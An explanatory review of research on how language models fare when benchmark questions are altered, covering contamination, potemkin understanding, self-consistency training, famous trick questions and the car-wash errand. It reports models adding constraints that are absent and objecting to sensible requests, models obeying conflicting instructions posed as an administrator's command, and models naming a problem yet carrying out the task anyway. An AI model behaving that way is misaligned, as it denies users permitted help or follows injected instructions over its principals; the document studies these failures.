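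Mirzadeh and colleagues had also considered arithmetic and thought it unlikely to explain much. In solutions by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 (9B), 98.9% of calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a four-step problem, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, much less than the 7.9-point drop they reported for this model. Arithmetic can therefore matter a great deal for one model and little for another.

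It seems to explain most of Phi-2's drop, which was by far the largest in the repeat. Długosz and colleagues changed the worked examples so that models would answer with short Python programs, and then ran the programs. Phi-2 now scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. Its score on the new versions had risen by 27 points, while its score on the originals had hardly changed. If memorized answers had been raising its score on the originals, the change of format might well have lowered it. A drop on rewritten questions therefore doesn't prove memorization, even when the drop is large and statistically significant.

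Larger numbers did not explain the drops for Gemma 2 (9B) and Mathstral, but both drops stopped being significant under all four alternative prompts the researchers tried. The researchers conclude, by ruling out other causes, that these two models were repeating patterns from their training data. Chance could still explain both drops, because neither was significant after correction for 20 tests.

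### Other changes to the same questions

An unchanged score can also be misleading. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original questions and 94.9% with new names and numbers, but 63.1% with an irrelevant detail added. A model could show this pattern if it had practised thousands of similar problems in which every number matters.

Some of these failures may be due to how the questions are written. One question asks how much more a customer's loaves cost than her muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the intended answer, but a person might also wonder why the question mentions it. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not report how well people did on these questions.

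More recent models still lose accuracy under some changes. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. It used language models to write a new story around each problem while keeping its numbers and answer, so a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour. It also applied this method to GSM-Symbolic and to GSM-Plus, an earlier collection of GSM8K problems with alterations such as rewording, changed arithmetic and distracting sentences.

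| Change to the GSM8K questions | Average drop | GPT-5, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| New story | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Mixed changes (GSM-Plus) | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| New names and numbers, plus new story | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Mixed changes, plus new story | 13.5 | 9.1 |

The three rows with new stories probably overstate the problem. Singh and colleagues first tried each new story on three other models and discarded many that all three solved. The original questions did not go through this filter, so the new ones would be harder on average even if changing the story made no difference. Some changes also added work or confusion. In one story, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets and ended up with 1% of her money as change. The intended answer is based on her starting with $1,100, but a reader could fairly take that as the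 amount she paid.

Models also seemed to remember some answers. In some faulty versions, the numbers had changed so that the original answer was no longer right, but models sometimes gave it anyway. Singh and colleagues also rewrote questions from tests outside mathematics. Accuracy fell by 5% on a test from 2022 but did not fall on one from November 2025. This is consistent with contamination of the older test, although the two tests also cover different skills.

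Recent papers report small drops in scores when only the names and numbers in a problem change. *GSM-SEM* reports an average drop of 2.4 points, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports drops of 4.6 points for a Qwen2.5 model, 0.7 for Llama 3.1 and 1.8 for Gemma 3. *Auditing the Judge* also cautions that the rewritten problems may not be new to the models, since their templates come from GSM8K. A small drop could therefore reflect soft contamination.

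*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied a wider range of changes to the same 100 questions. Except in the first row, the scores below give more weight to questions that changed more.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
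| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Irrelevant sentences barely affected o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models may have improved generally, or their developers may have targeted this weakness after earlier papers publicized it. The added sentences may also have been easier to ignore than those in GSM-Symbolic. All four models did worse when a question came with conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a command presented as coming from an administrator. A model that fails these questions may be following the wrong instruction rather than making a mathematical mistake.

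Golsefid also made some questions impossible to answer. When essential information was missing, the models flagged the problem 92% to 95% of the time. But when the question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7% or 8% of the time, and otherwise usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt's request for a numerical answer may have encouraged this, although it did not stop them from flagging missing information. Phi-4-mini, which had the lowest score on the original questions, flagged the impossible premise 47% of the time.

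## Explaining a concept and applying it

The rewritten maths problems test whether a model can use a method, not whether it can explain one. A model may be far better at explaining a rule than at following it, as GPT-4o was with the ABAB rhyme scheme. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to measure how common this failure is. They call it potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which are façades made to look like real settlements.

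Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore ask a few good questions and infer whether someone understands the concept. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. They define a keystone as a smallest set of questions for which any person whose *f* agrees with *f*\* on the set also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but not everywhere. So an exam designed for people is a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

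### The potemkin rate

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The keystone for each is its definition. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use them in three ways:

- **Classification:** decide whether a text is an instance of the concept.
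- **Generation:** write an instance that meets extra conditions, such as including the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** change a text so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. In classification, a model could get half the answers right by guessing, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 means "no better than chance". They did not double the other two rates.

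| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 to 0.52 |

Classification has the highest rate, but the models actually made the fewest mistakes there.

The averages also depend heavily on the choice of concepts. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation question in game theory, but only 18% of those about psychological biases. For editing, the researchers collected ten answers per game-theory concept and one for each of the others, so 630 of the 791 answers in the editing average are about game theory.

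In one of the editing questions, John and Alexa are going on a first date and can each dress up or down. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a web page that reproduces benchmark items, gives the question with several models' answers. The payoffs are below, with John's first.

| | Alexa dresses up | Alexa dresses down |
|---|---|---|
| John dresses up | 2, −3 | −10, −10 |
| John dresses down | −10, −10 | 5, 5 |

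The model has to turn this into a symmetric game, in which payoffs depend on what the players do and not on who they are. Only the top-left cell breaks this rule, so giving both players the same payoff there is enough. GPT-4o gave them 3 each. DeepSeek-V3 returned the original payoffs unchanged. Qwen2-VL swapped the top-left and bottom-right cells, which left the unequal pair in the game. If DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-VL had defined a symmetric game correctly, their answers are potemkins.

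Gemini 2.0's answer gave each player 2 if both dressed up, 5 if both dressed down and −10 otherwise. That game is symmetric, but the page lists the answer as incorrect. The page cuts long answers short, so there may have been a mistake in the part it doesn't show. The program that graded the game-theory answers may also have misread a correct answer. If it often misread correct answers, the editing rate is too high.

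### Whether people do the same

A forum post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorize definitions they cannot apply. If so, defining a concept correctly does not show that even a person understands it, and a model that defines a concept but misuses it is failing in a way people also do. The post's author wishes the researchers had given the tasks to people too, but expects that people would do better than the models.

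Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that one definition may be too little evidence, since a teacher might also want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times. They therefore ran a simulation in which a model passed the keystone only if it defined a concept and also classified several examples correctly. This only modestly improved its performance on ten further questions. They answer the worry that people would fail the tasks too with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

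The simulation answers the complaint about single definitions well. The examples answer it less well, because the researchers selected them to illustrate inhuman mistakes. They show that such mistakes happen, but not what share of the 40% they make up. Many people who know the definition would struggle with some of the tasks. One asks for a three-by-three game with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can gain without someone else losing). Another asks whether the writer of a Reddit post shows a particular bias, and the answer key is the majority view of three psychologists. The models disagreed with that key on 31% to 41% of the posts, though most models could write examples of the same biases fairly reliably. Part of that disagreement may come from posts that are hard to judge.

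Questions about using a concept may also be on harder subjects than questions about recalling it. *KLEAR* (2026), an evaluation of models in Korean, found this problem when it sorted existing questions by how much application they required. Professional licensing exams supplied 72.8% of the questions at the most demanding level, but no more than 33.4% at any other. *KLEAR* therefore uses matched questions that require the same knowledge but different amounts of application. It also separates errors in which the model had the fact wrong from errors in which it misapplied the right rule, a distinction the potemkin rate does not make.

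### When more definitions become correct

The potemkin rate leaves out concepts that a model defines wrongly, so it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a test has 10 easy concepts and 10 hard ones, with 10 generation questions on each. An older model can define only the easy concepts, while a newer one can define all 20.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on easy concepts | 20 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
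| Wrong answers on hard concepts | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Error rate on all questions | 80 of 200 = 40% | 60 of 200 = 30% |
| Concepts that count | Easy only | All |
| Potemkin rate | 20 of 100 = 20% | 60 of 200 = 30% |

The newer model is better at everything, but its potemkin rate is higher. Conversely, a model that could no longer define the hard concepts would have a lower rate. This hardly matters in the published test, because only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. It could matter a lot with more difficult concepts, so researchers would do better to compare models only on concepts that both can define.

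### Models that judge their own examples

In another test, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of contradictions, again doubled. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself 32% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. The reasoning models did much better, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03.

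A longer version of the test starts from an MMLU question that the model has answered correctly. The model writes and answers five related questions, makes a copy of each answer with a subtle error, and grades both versions. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered "third cousins", but rejected that answer when grading. The grade was wrong, because the brothers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both people.

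Across all models, the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because every disagreement means the model made a mistake in one role or the other, but a mistake it makes in both roles produces no disagreement. Some of the mistakes may be careless slips rather than misunderstandings, though.

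Reasoning models had no advantage here. o3-mini scored 0.66 against GPT-4o's 0.46, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.50 against DeepSeek-V3's 0.38, where higher is worse. It isn't clear why reasoning models did so well on one self-judging test and not on the other. Better models may write harder questions and plant subtler errors, which would make their own grading harder.

Nobody can leak the questions in these tests, because the model writes them during the test. That rules out exact contamination, but the concepts stay the same, and models often use stock examples. The items on Stanford AIMS Lab's page include the prisoner's dilemma and rock, paper, scissors, which will have appeared many times in any model's training data.

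A model can also agree with itself and be wrong, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's example of the pseudocertainty effect, also on that page. People show this bias when they treat an outcome as certain although it depends on an uncertain earlier step. In Claude's example, a contestant can take a 25% chance of $1,000, or a 75% chance of reaching a second stage that always pays $1,000. Claude wrote that both options give a 25% chance of winning. The two-stage option actually gives 75%, so choosing it is sensible rather than biased. Claude later judged the example valid, which counts as a success on the test.

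Contradictory answers can be misleading too. GPT-4o wrote a correct non-example of iterated dominance, a way of simplifying games by removing inferior strategies, and labelled it as one. It then wrongly said yes when asked whether the passage was an instance of the concept. It may have misunderstood iterated dominance, or it may have thought the question was whether the passage was about iterated dominance, which it was.

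### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can train models directly for this kind of agreement, and researchers knew how before anyone measured potemkins. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), Li, Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They define generator-validator consistency as the share of cases in which a model's judgment of an answer fits the answer it gave. A model that approved everything would score perfectly on a naive version of this test, so they asked for deliberately wrong answers as well as right ones, or had the model choose between two texts in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time.

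Their fix needs no answer key. They had Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, answer questions and then judge its own answers. They kept only the pairs in which the answer and the judgment agreed, fine-tuned the model on those, and repeated the process with the new model. After three rounds, average consistency on six tasks had risen from 65.1% to 94.1%. Training on all the pairs, without the filter, gave 63.4%.

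This is a targeted fix, so the researchers also checked whether it carried over to material outside the training set.

| Unseen material | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions from another dataset | 71.4% | 86.1% |
| New writing styles | 65.9% | 87.1% |
| New categories of harmful question | 75.3% | 89.9% |

The model had learned more than its training examples, but each of these tests is close to a task from training. None checks whether a model trained to give consistent answers about trivia would also do so about arithmetic.

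Consistency also improved much more than accuracy on some tasks. On trivia questions, consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, while accuracy rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. In another task, the model has to change one number in a sum to reach a new total. For example, it can change the total of 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 from 109 to 52 by replacing the 4 with a 1. Between the first and third rounds of training, consistency on this task rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, but accuracy in producing answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%. A developer could therefore use this method to improve a model's incoherence score without teaching it much about the concepts.

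*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, which requires the model's scores as generator and as validator to correlate across all the candidate answers to a question. On this measure, its training method narrowed the gap by 31.8% on average, so most of the gap remained. The improvement carried over to other tasks and to new words.

### Tests of newer models

Retests of the definition and use tasks on models released after the original paper are hard to find. The closest study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 12 kinds of self-judging question. It did not ask the models for definitions, and it replaced the 32 published concepts with 491 that the models themselves identified in questions from five existing benchmarks.

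On average, the models accepted 94% of their own examples and recognized 83% of their own non-examples. They did worst when they had to give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judge the explanation. They recognized it as incomplete 46% of the time, slightly below chance.

The good scores are not clear evidence of progress, because the models that came close to perfect agreement on several tests of examples and attributes included GPT-4o, which had contradicted itself 32% of the time a year earlier. Both the concepts and the prompts had changed. The new prompts told the model to write only the example and not to say whether it was valid, which may have removed confusions like the one over iterated dominance.

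Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models' consistency with their medical safety, using mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. The finding rests on a comparison of at most ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it, and the association across models weakened considerably without the test of incomplete explanations. The finding is at least a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as a sign of reliability.

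Other recent studies find related gaps, though none of them uses the 32 concepts. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) used SimpleToM, an existing test in which a model identifies what a character in a story knows, then predicts or judges the character's behaviour. A Llama model recognized the mental state 99.4% of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5% of the time. The smallest gap for any model was 21 percentage points.

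*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) looked at long brainstorming conversations in which a model broke a constraint it could still state. Under pressure from the user, GPT-5.4 did this in 7.9% of conversations according to a Claude Opus judge and 42.1% according to a GPT-5.4 judge. Because the judges differed so much, a later model's lower rate would mean little unless the same judge had graded both models.

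The gap between defining a concept and using it may well have narrowed since early 2025, but nobody seems to have shown that it has closed. The published questions are now poor evidence either way. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, but later models may have been trained on them, and some of the yes-or-no answers are on the web. New examples of the same 32 concepts would only partly fix this, because a model trained on those concepts might generalize only to new examples of them. A convincing retest would use other concepts, start by asking for definitions, and run GPT-4o again with the same prompts.

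## Trick questions that became famous

Some failures become famous outside research. For a time, many chatbots could not count the r's in "strawberry", and users shared screenshots of the wrong answers. Developers see these posts too, and Anthropic has published some of the instructions it wrote in response to such failures.

### Instructions for known failures

Anthropic releases the system prompts for its Claude apps, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. In the prompt for the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which appears in Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company conceded that Claude can overlook small changes to well-known puzzles and get them wrong. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out in February 2025, had two instructions for such questions:

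- When a user asks Claude to count words, letters or characters, it should number each one before answering.
- When a user shows Claude a classic puzzle, it should first quote every premise word for word, to confirm that the puzzle is not a new variant.

The earliest published prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, contain neither.

Asking a model to number a word's letters or quote a puzzle's premises makes it write out details it might otherwise skip. A model receives a word as one or a few tokens, not as separate letters, so numbering the letters forces it to spell the word. Quoting the premises repeats any detail changed from the famous version shortly before the model answers.

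The writer Drew Breunig called such lines hotfixes in O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*. He reported that Claude 4, which launched without them, still got the strawberry question right, and he inferred that Anthropic had trained it to do what the instructions used to require. That is plausible, but the strawberry question is weak evidence because by 2025 a model could have learned the answer from the web.

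Letter counts for ordinary paragraphs are much less likely to be online. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave models five attempts to count a single character in each of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was right at least once for only 30% of the shorter paragraphs, and GPT-4o for 15%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so for all of them. The researchers did not test Claude 4.

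Anthropic's system prompts do not apply to its API, the interface that software uses to reach the model. Most researchers test through the API, so Claude 3.7 could count letters correctly in the app and fail in a study. A researcher can measure an instruction's effect by running the same model through the API with and without it.

A published system prompt is better evidence that a model once failed than that the failure has been fixed. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) remarks that people can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do. But an instruction missing from the published prompt may still be in use. Willison notes that Anthropic did not publish Claude 4's tool instructions. In a newer edition of *System prompts*, Anthropic explains that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which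 applies only to some chats with web search turned off.

Claude 3.7 still failed some famous questions when it launched. According to *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a review from that time, the model lost a game of counting to 22 against Colin Fraser, who collects chatbots' mistakes. The reviewer wonders whether such questions have become special blind spots. Fame could cause this, because people who mock a wrong answer online also repeat it.

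### Riddles without the trick

Three groups have since measured the failure behind the puzzle instruction. They change a famous puzzle so that its usual answer is wrong, often by making the puzzle much easier. Unlike base-9 sums, these puzzles involve no unfamiliar rule, so a solver only has to read the question carefully.

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a condition or number changed so that the correct answer is different. Leading models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants. They often gave the stock solution to the original puzzle, with reasons that no longer applied, an error the researchers call phantom recall. The best of five small open models, a Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, gave 74 correct answers, about half the number of variants.

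Malek and colleagues simplified 97 well-known puzzles by changing each as little as possible. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two counts would have to reach 0, so their starting difference would have to be a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

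The simplified version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. If each of them meets a yellow one, all 47 chameleons end up maroon. o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all become the same color, but it reached this answer by working through the argument for the original puzzle and finding that it no longer ruled the outcome out. That does not prove the outcome is possible, and o1 gave no sequence of meetings that would produce it.

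A model might fail the simplified puzzles because it has memorized the originals or because it cannot solve even the easy problem. To distinguish these causes, the researchers retold 64 of the simplified puzzles in new settings. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. The table shows five of the nine models they tested.

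| Model | Original puzzle | Simplified | Simplified and retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better on the retold versions. GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost, so resemblance to the famous puzzles probably caused most of its decline. Some of the gain may have come from clearer wording, since language models drafted the new versions. OpenAI's o3 showed no decline on these 64 puzzles, but on the full set of 97 its score fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

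Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested newer models in a similar way. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

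| | Genuine riddles | Look-alikes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

About 91% of the models' mistakes on the look-alikes came from inventing a trick where there was none.

To check for memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word, as other researchers had done with Qwen2.5 and MATH-500. Models that recited more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. General ability might explain that correlation, since a stronger model could be better at both remembering and reasoning. But the more closely a model could recite a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the look-alike, which general ability does not easily explain.

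The models produced these scores with reasoning modes switched off, and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some of the look-alikes are odd enough to seem like trick questions, such as one that asks how someone who had 10 peaches and lost 3 can now have 7. But people usually took the same questions literally. Gemini 3.1 Pro also took most of the look-alikes literally, and had the smallest drop of the nine models.

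Training a model on thousands of look-alikes would probably raise its score on them, but the model might learn only to take every riddle literally and start failing the genuine ones. It would still look completely successful on a test made up only of look-alikes. An average over both kinds of question can also mislead, since people and models in this study made opposite mistakes but scored only 2 points apart. A sound test needs both kinds, with a separate score for each.

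### The car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated attempts.

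Li and colleagues investigated the mistake by measuring how much probability each of seven open models gave to "walk" and to "drive" at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. As a control, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is close and drive if it is far. A model that accounts for the need to bring the car should favour driving to the car wash at every distance, whatever it favours for the coffee shop.

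None of the seven models had a flat curve of that kind. Their preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way on both trips, and mentioning the car wash only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In six models, the shift was too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances, so they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

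The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving to the car wash at every distance, mainly because it favoured walking only weakly for any destination. The researchers' score is the logarithm of the odds of walking, so 0 means that both answers are equally likely. For coffee only 10 metres away, the model scored 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. Changing the destination to a car wash lowered its scores by an average of 2.5, and subtracting that from 0.9 gives −1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of driving. Other models' scores fell by up to 10.1, but they started with a stronger preference for walking.

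As with the riddles, these results concern immediate answers, since the researchers read the probabilities straight after the question, before the model could reason in writing. They also tested open models, which are generally weaker than the leading commercial ones.

### Taking the constraint away

Probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so Li and colleagues also wrote CORE-100, a test that needs only answers. It has 100 pairs of everyday choices. In one version in each pair, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting option, and in the other, a small edit removes that constraint. One edit, for instance, replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. In the car wash question, the equivalent would be going there to buy a gift card, which can be done on foot. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on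 the answer to each version and the edit reversed the answer.

The researchers measure selectivity. They take how often a model chooses the more demanding option when the constraint applies and subtract how often it does so when the constraint is absent. A perfect model would score 100 points. A model that always said "drive" would score 0, even though it would correctly answer every question with a constraint. They tested ten models as they stood in July 2026, and the table shows four of them.

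| | Demanding option, constraint present | Demanding option, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures. The people's score is somewhat flattering, because their judgments also decided which pairs to keep.)

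All ten models applied a constraint that was absent more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the questions with constraints but fourth in selectivity. These results do not show that any developer overcorrected, because the researchers did not compare versions of a model from before and after the car-wash question spread. A general tendency to give cautious advice could produce the same results.

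Their prompt experiments show more directly how a fix can overcorrect. Before each question, they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in it was unavailable. The model's accuracy hardly changed on questions with a real constraint, but it chose the demanding option 31 points more often on questions without one, and its selectivity fell from 84 to about 53 points.

They also tested four models with three milder prompts, which asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt gave a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. That prompt raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1, which was already among the best, by 4 points.

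Yet one of these prompts had seemed to work in an earlier test of 500 questions by the same researchers. When GPT-5.4 had to list the conditions for reaching the goal, the share of questions it answered correctly in all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because it improved on questions without a constraint. On questions with one, which the prompt was meant to help with, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

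Overshooting can also affect grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers with a rubric that described each scenario's constraint. When the constraint was absent, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. It made no mistakes with a rubric that contained only the question, the correct answer and the response. A researcher who used the first rubric could wrongly conclude that the model being tested was applying constraints needlessly, when only the grader was doing so.

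### Similar errands

Scores on the viral question itself soon became hard to interpret because the answer was online. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped some of the models they tested. Parallel questions are more informative, and models did worst on those most like the car wash, where a particular object has to be at the destination. Accuracy on these questions was 73% across the ten models and 47% for GPT-5.4. Across the ten models, accuracy was at least 92% on every other kind of constraint. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. These models evidently had no general solution to car-wash questions in July 2026.

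Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions that hide an impossible step among numbers and practical details. In some, a person wants to carry water in a slotted spoon or refuel an electric car at a petrol station. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not go on to plan the task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, at 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%.

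These scores do not show how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed them, and selected the final set partly for how badly it failed. Telling a model to check whether a task was feasible raised its score substantially. But the test has no plain versions, so it cannot show whether this instruction also made the model object to sensible requests, as happened with DeepSeek R1.

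In many of the failures, the models could state the relevant fact but did not apply it, as with GPT-4o and its rhymes. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the problem in 44% of its answers and carried out the request anyway. In such cases, when the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, GLM-5.1 and three other models answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

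No paired results seem to exist for the leading models of late 2026. If they all recommend driving to the car wash, that will show little unless they also recommend driving to the tyre shop and walking to buy the gift card.

### Whether developers train for the pelican

If a developer had trained a model on the car-wash question alone, the model should do better on it than on similar errands. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for another famous prompt. Whenever a major new model comes out, Willison asks it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The model has to write the picture as SVG, code that describes shapes and their positions. The prompt tests drawing rather than whether a model contradicts itself, but developers have a similar temptation to train for one well-known case.

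Castillo tested the famous prompt alongside similar ones by combining eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat), which made 48 pairs. Seven models from different companies each drew every pair three times, producing 1,008 images. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

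The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd out of 48. That does not rule out special training, because both pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw. Castillo therefore compared each company's drawings of a pair with the average for that pair, which removes differences in difficulty. But a company might be ahead on the famous pair because its model draws all pelicans or all bicycles well. The interaction term measures any lead that remains after accounting for this.

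Suppose, for example, that one company leads the average by these amounts:

| | Other vehicles | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Other animals | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Pelican | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |

The company is ahead by 0.2 points in general, with an extra 0.1 for pelicans and an extra 0.2 for bicycles, so its expected lead on a pelican riding a bicycle is 0.5 points. Its actual lead is 0.9. The remaining 0.4 points are the interaction, which is specific to that combination and would be a sign of training on it.

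None of the seven companies' models had a statistically significant interaction for the famous pair. The largest was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12). None had a significant advantage on pelicans either. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash drew bicycles 0.27 points better than expected, which would be significant on its own (p = 0.022) but not after correction for the 21 comparisons Castillo made.

Castillo also looked for signs of a memorized picture. All 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle faced right, and no other pair was unanimous. But most drawings of pelicans faced right, as did most drawings with bicycles, and two other pairs had 20 out of 21. If each of the 21 drawings had a 90% chance of facing right, all of them would do so about 11% of the time, so one unanimous result among 48 pairs is not surprising.

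The audit could easily have missed a modest effect. Its 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.6 points either way on average, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 5, and each company contributed only three drawings of the famous pair. A single model gave all the scores, and Castillo did not check whether it would give the same ratings twice.

Because the design compares each company with the average, it would also miss a boost that all seven had given themselves equally. Such a boost would just make the famous pair look easier to draw. The pair's low rank makes a large shared boost less likely, but a model from before the prompt became famous would give a better baseline.

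The grid also cannot detect training on SVG drawings in general, which is a form of training on the test task. A model trained on thousands of them would improve across all 48 pairs, and its results would look the same as those of a model that was simply good at drawing. Castillo thinks such general training is the more plausible explanation, and says that Google openly works on SVG drawing in this way.

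## Searching open training data for relatives of test questions

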